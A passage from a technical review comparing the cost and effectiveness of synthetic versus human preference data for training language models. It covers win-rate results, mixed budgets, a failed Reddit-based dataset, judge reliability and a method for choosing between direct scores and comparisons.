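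Most of the improvement from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars spent, and on summarisation from the first $100. After that, win rates levelled off or fell. When the budget reached $1,000, Olmo's win rate on helpfulness dropped from 87.6% to 79.4%, while the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Wherever the win rate changed by more than one point, that share moved in the opposite direction, so a developer could use it as a simple warning sign. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that the later examples added little because they all came from one small model and one judge.

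The best human data for helpfulness was HelpSteer3, whose annotators compared chatbot answers under explicit guidelines. Policies trained on up to $1,000 of this data stayed close to the untrained model. With 10,000 comparisons, which cost $13,000, they beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summarisation, human comparisons from the TL;DR dataset did worse than synthetic data for all three models. Llama reached 59% with $13,000 of human data and 72% with synthetic data.

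The pattern held when the team varied the human price from $1.00 to $1.60 per comparison, but Liu and colleagues' prices are lower, at $0.10 to $0.70. At those prices, the same 10,000 comparisons would cost $1,000 to $7,000, so human data would compete with synthetic data on helpfulness for as little as $1,000. A lower price would not change the summarisation result, because even the largest human datasets in the experiment did not match the synthetic ones.

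### When a few human comparisons do harm

Qwen could already summarise fairly well before training, and a small human dataset made it worse:

| Human comparisons | Cost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 153 | $200 | 23% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 307 | $400 | 21% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 8,000 | $10,400 | 45% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
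| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

The team had to spend $7,800 before the model's win rate returned to its starting level. The team attributes this to a little fine-tuning disrupting an existing ability before there is enough data to improve on it. Olmo and Llama started with win rates near zero on this task, so they had almost no existing ability to disrupt. The win rates were measured after both stages of training, so they don't show whether imitation or DPO caused the drop.

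A small set of human labels can instead be used to train a probe that labels more data. Galatolo and Beloucif's activation probe needed only 500 human labels. After DPO on its pseudo-labels, all five of their models won more often than they lost against the versions they started from, which had already been through supervised fine-tuning on other data.

### Mixing the two sources

Banerjee and colleagues tested splitting a $13,000 budget between human and synthetic comparisons. A human helpfulness comparison costs about 130 times as much as a synthetic one, so even spending 90% of the budget on human data buys 14 synthetic comparisons for each human one. They therefore chose mixtures that spent 95% to 99% of the budget on human data. On average over two runs, no mixture beat spending the whole budget on the better source, and several did worse than either source alone.

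With Llama on summarisation, for example, every mixture scored between 52% and 56%, below the 59% for human data alone and the 72% for synthetic data alone. Spending $100 on synthetic data had produced most of the gain from it, and even the mixture with the least synthetic data had more pairs than $100 would buy, about 6,700. Adding 9,900 human comparisons to those pairs seems to have made the policy worse.

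The result applies when all the labels go into one training set. Human labels can help more when researchers use them to decide which cheap labels to trust, as Liu and colleagues did. In their project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to a small starting set brought almost no improvement.

### A human dataset that failed

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) takes its comparisons from Reddit. It treats a comment as preferred if it scored higher than another comment on the same post despite being written later. For all three base models, policies trained on SHP were worse than the untrained model, even though Banerjee and colleagues had restricted the data to four question-and-answer forums, kept one pair per post and required the winner to have more than twice the loser's score.

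They suggest that Reddit scores reflect humour and visibility as well as helpfulness, and that imitating forum comments teaches a chatbot the wrong style. WorldPM's experiments are consistent with this, since Reddit votes trained a weaker reward model than Stack Exchange votes. The original HH-RLHF comparisons did better than SHP but worse than HelpSteer3, even though the test prompts for helpfulness came from HH-RLHF.

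### How much the cost comparison can show

The win rates depend on a language-model judge, which two of the paper's authors checked on only 50 items per task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80%. On summarisation, the judge agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, and they agreed with each other only 60%. With 50 items, each of these figures could be off by 11 to 14 points. A second language model agreed with the judge on 84% of a much larger set of helpfulness comparisons, but on only 66% for summarisation.

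The summarisation test may also favour synthetic data. The model that labelled the synthetic summaries and the judge that scored the final policies received similar instructions, with the same three criteria of coverage, accuracy and coherence. The judge was also told to put conciseness ahead of these criteria, and policies trained on synthetic data wrote shorter summaries, averaging 92 tokens compared with 213 for policies trained on human data.

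The two kinds of data also differ in their answers, not just their labels. The synthetic answers came from a model already tuned to follow instructions, and each policy learned to imitate the preferred answers. Some of the gain could therefore come from the answers rather than the labels. Paying people to label the same pairs would separate the two effects.

DPO results also don't show how good a separate reward model the same money would buy. When Melikidze and colleagues compared ways of building preference datasets, the one that gave the best DPO policy gave the worst reward model. Cheap synthetic pairs may also train a poor reward model even when they train a good DPO policy, since they all come from one model.

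### Direct scores or comparisons?

A team that pays people for feedback must also decide what to ask them. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice for items that two AI models have already scored. A person can either give an item's true score or just say which AI score is closer to it. A true score costs ρ times as much as a comparison, but it also shows which AI score is closer.

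Their aim is to estimate a statistic, such as how strongly words like "maybe" go with politeness, and not to train a reward model. They treat the choice as a missing-data problem. Every item has a true score and a correct comparison, but both are hidden until someone pays to reveal them. Their method, Preference-Calibrated Active Learning, has four steps:

1. Take a first batch of items with direct scores, and use it to estimate how informative each kind of judgment is.
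2. For each remaining item, set the chances of buying a direct score, a comparison or nothing, so that the final estimate has the lowest variance the budget allows.
3. Buy judgments at random according to those chances.
4. Calculate the statistic from the direct scores, giving more weight to items that were unlikely to get one, then use the comparisons and AI scores to reduce the remaining error.

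The trade-off is easiest to see when every item has the same chances and the method predicts the missing information as well as possible. Rearranged, Dong and colleagues' formula makes the variance proportional to

(e₁ − e₂)/a + (e₂ − e₃)/b + e₃.

Here a is the share of items with a direct score, and b is the share with either a direct score or a comparison. The number e₁ measures the information in a direct score, e₂ is the part of it that one can predict from the comparison and the AI scores, and e₃ is the part that one can predict from the AI scores alone. It is worth buying some comparisons if

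ρ > (e₁ − e₃)/(e₂ − e₃).

Suppose e₁ is 100, e₂ is 70 and e₃ is 20. The right-hand side is then 80/50, so comparisons are worth buying if a direct score costs more than 1.6 times as much as a comparison. If a direct score costs 10 times as much, the best plan is to buy about 2.9 comparisons for each direct score. Comparisons then take 22% of the budget, and the first two terms of the variance are 31% lower than if the whole budget went on direct scores.

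Comparisons can't completely replace direct scores. If both AI scores are 5 points too high, a comparison identifies the better one but not the error they share. In the formula, the variance grows without limit as *a* approaches zero.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness, with AI scores from GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. They assumed a direct score cost 20 to 200 times as much as a comparison. At every price, their method gave the shortest confidence intervals, which contained the correct value about as often as they should. A simpler version that gave every item equal chances came second. Both did better than spending the whole budget on direct scores, with or without help from the AI scores. They call the gain substantial but don't give a percentage.

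The gain would probably be smaller in practice. The team derived the comparisons from the human ratings, so they contained none of the mistakes people make when comparing. The budget also excluded the first 1,000 rated requests, which the method needed to plan its spending. And people have to read an item before they can compare its AI scores, so a direct score may cost much less than 20 times as much as a comparison.

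### Why the savings don't add up

The table lists the main savings and gains. "Simulated" means that a model gave the feedback.

| Study | Signal | Human judgments | Baseline | Measure | Reported saving or gain | Real people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Uncertain pairs, labelled during training | None (under 20,000 simulated) | 200,000 labels collected before training | Win rate against the starting model | At least 10 times fewer labels | No |
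| Melikidze and colleagues | Pairs with a large expected gap in quality | None (5,000 to 10,000 simulated) | 60,000 random pairs | Four benchmarks after DPO | At least 6 times fewer labels | No |
| Galatolo and Beloucif | Probe on internal activations | 500 | DPO on human labels alone | Win rate on HH-RLHF | Equal to 1,000 to 2,500 labels | Yes, from a public dataset |
| Xie and colleagues, Auto-Rubric | Written criteria | 70 | Same 8-billion-parameter judge without criteria | Four reward model benchmarks | 2.8 points higher | Yes, from existing data |
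| Xu and colleagues, RLTHF | AI labels with human corrections | About 6,500 or 9,700 | Human labels for every pair | Win rate after DPO | 93% to 94% fewer human labels | Partly, as a reward model had corrected the labels |
| Wang, Lin and colleagues, WorldPM | Forum votes, then comparisons | 7,000, plus votes | Same comparisons without votes | Reward model accuracy | 3.3 points higher at 72 billion parameters | Yes |
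| Wiliński and colleagues, PARED | Expert demonstrations | None (4,000 simulated demonstrations) | SFT on the same demonstrations | Win rate against the original model | 6.8 points higher | No |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Synthetic comparisons | None | Human comparisons at equal cost | Win rate against reference answers | As good or better up to $1,000 | Only in the baseline |

The rows can't be ranked because they have no common unit. Some show the same result with fewer labels, and others show a better result from the same data. Converting between the two depends on how fast accuracy rises with more labels. A gain of 3.3 points is equivalent to about nine times as many labels at the rate Bai and colleagues measured, but to fewer than four times as many at the faster rate reported for WebGPT.

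The baselines also differ, and a method that saves a large percentage can still be expensive. At $1.30 per comparison, RLTHF's corrections for HH-RLHF would cost about $12,600, while the probe's 500 labels would cost $650.

The methods from Asghari, Melikidze and Xu and their colleagues partly save the same labels, so their savings can't simply be multiplied. Doing so would suggest that about 200 labels could replace 200,000. Suppose a model can already predict the answer for 90 of 100 pairs. With active selection, people would label only the other 10. They would label the same 10 if an AI judge handled the easy pairs. Using both methods would still take 10 human labels, though multiplying the savings would predict one.

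A method's benefit also changes with the amount of data. For example, WorldPM's gain from forum votes almost disappeared with 800,000 comparisons. With only 200 comparisons, far below Gao and colleagues' threshold of about 2,000, a reward model might be too poor to help choose which pairs to label.
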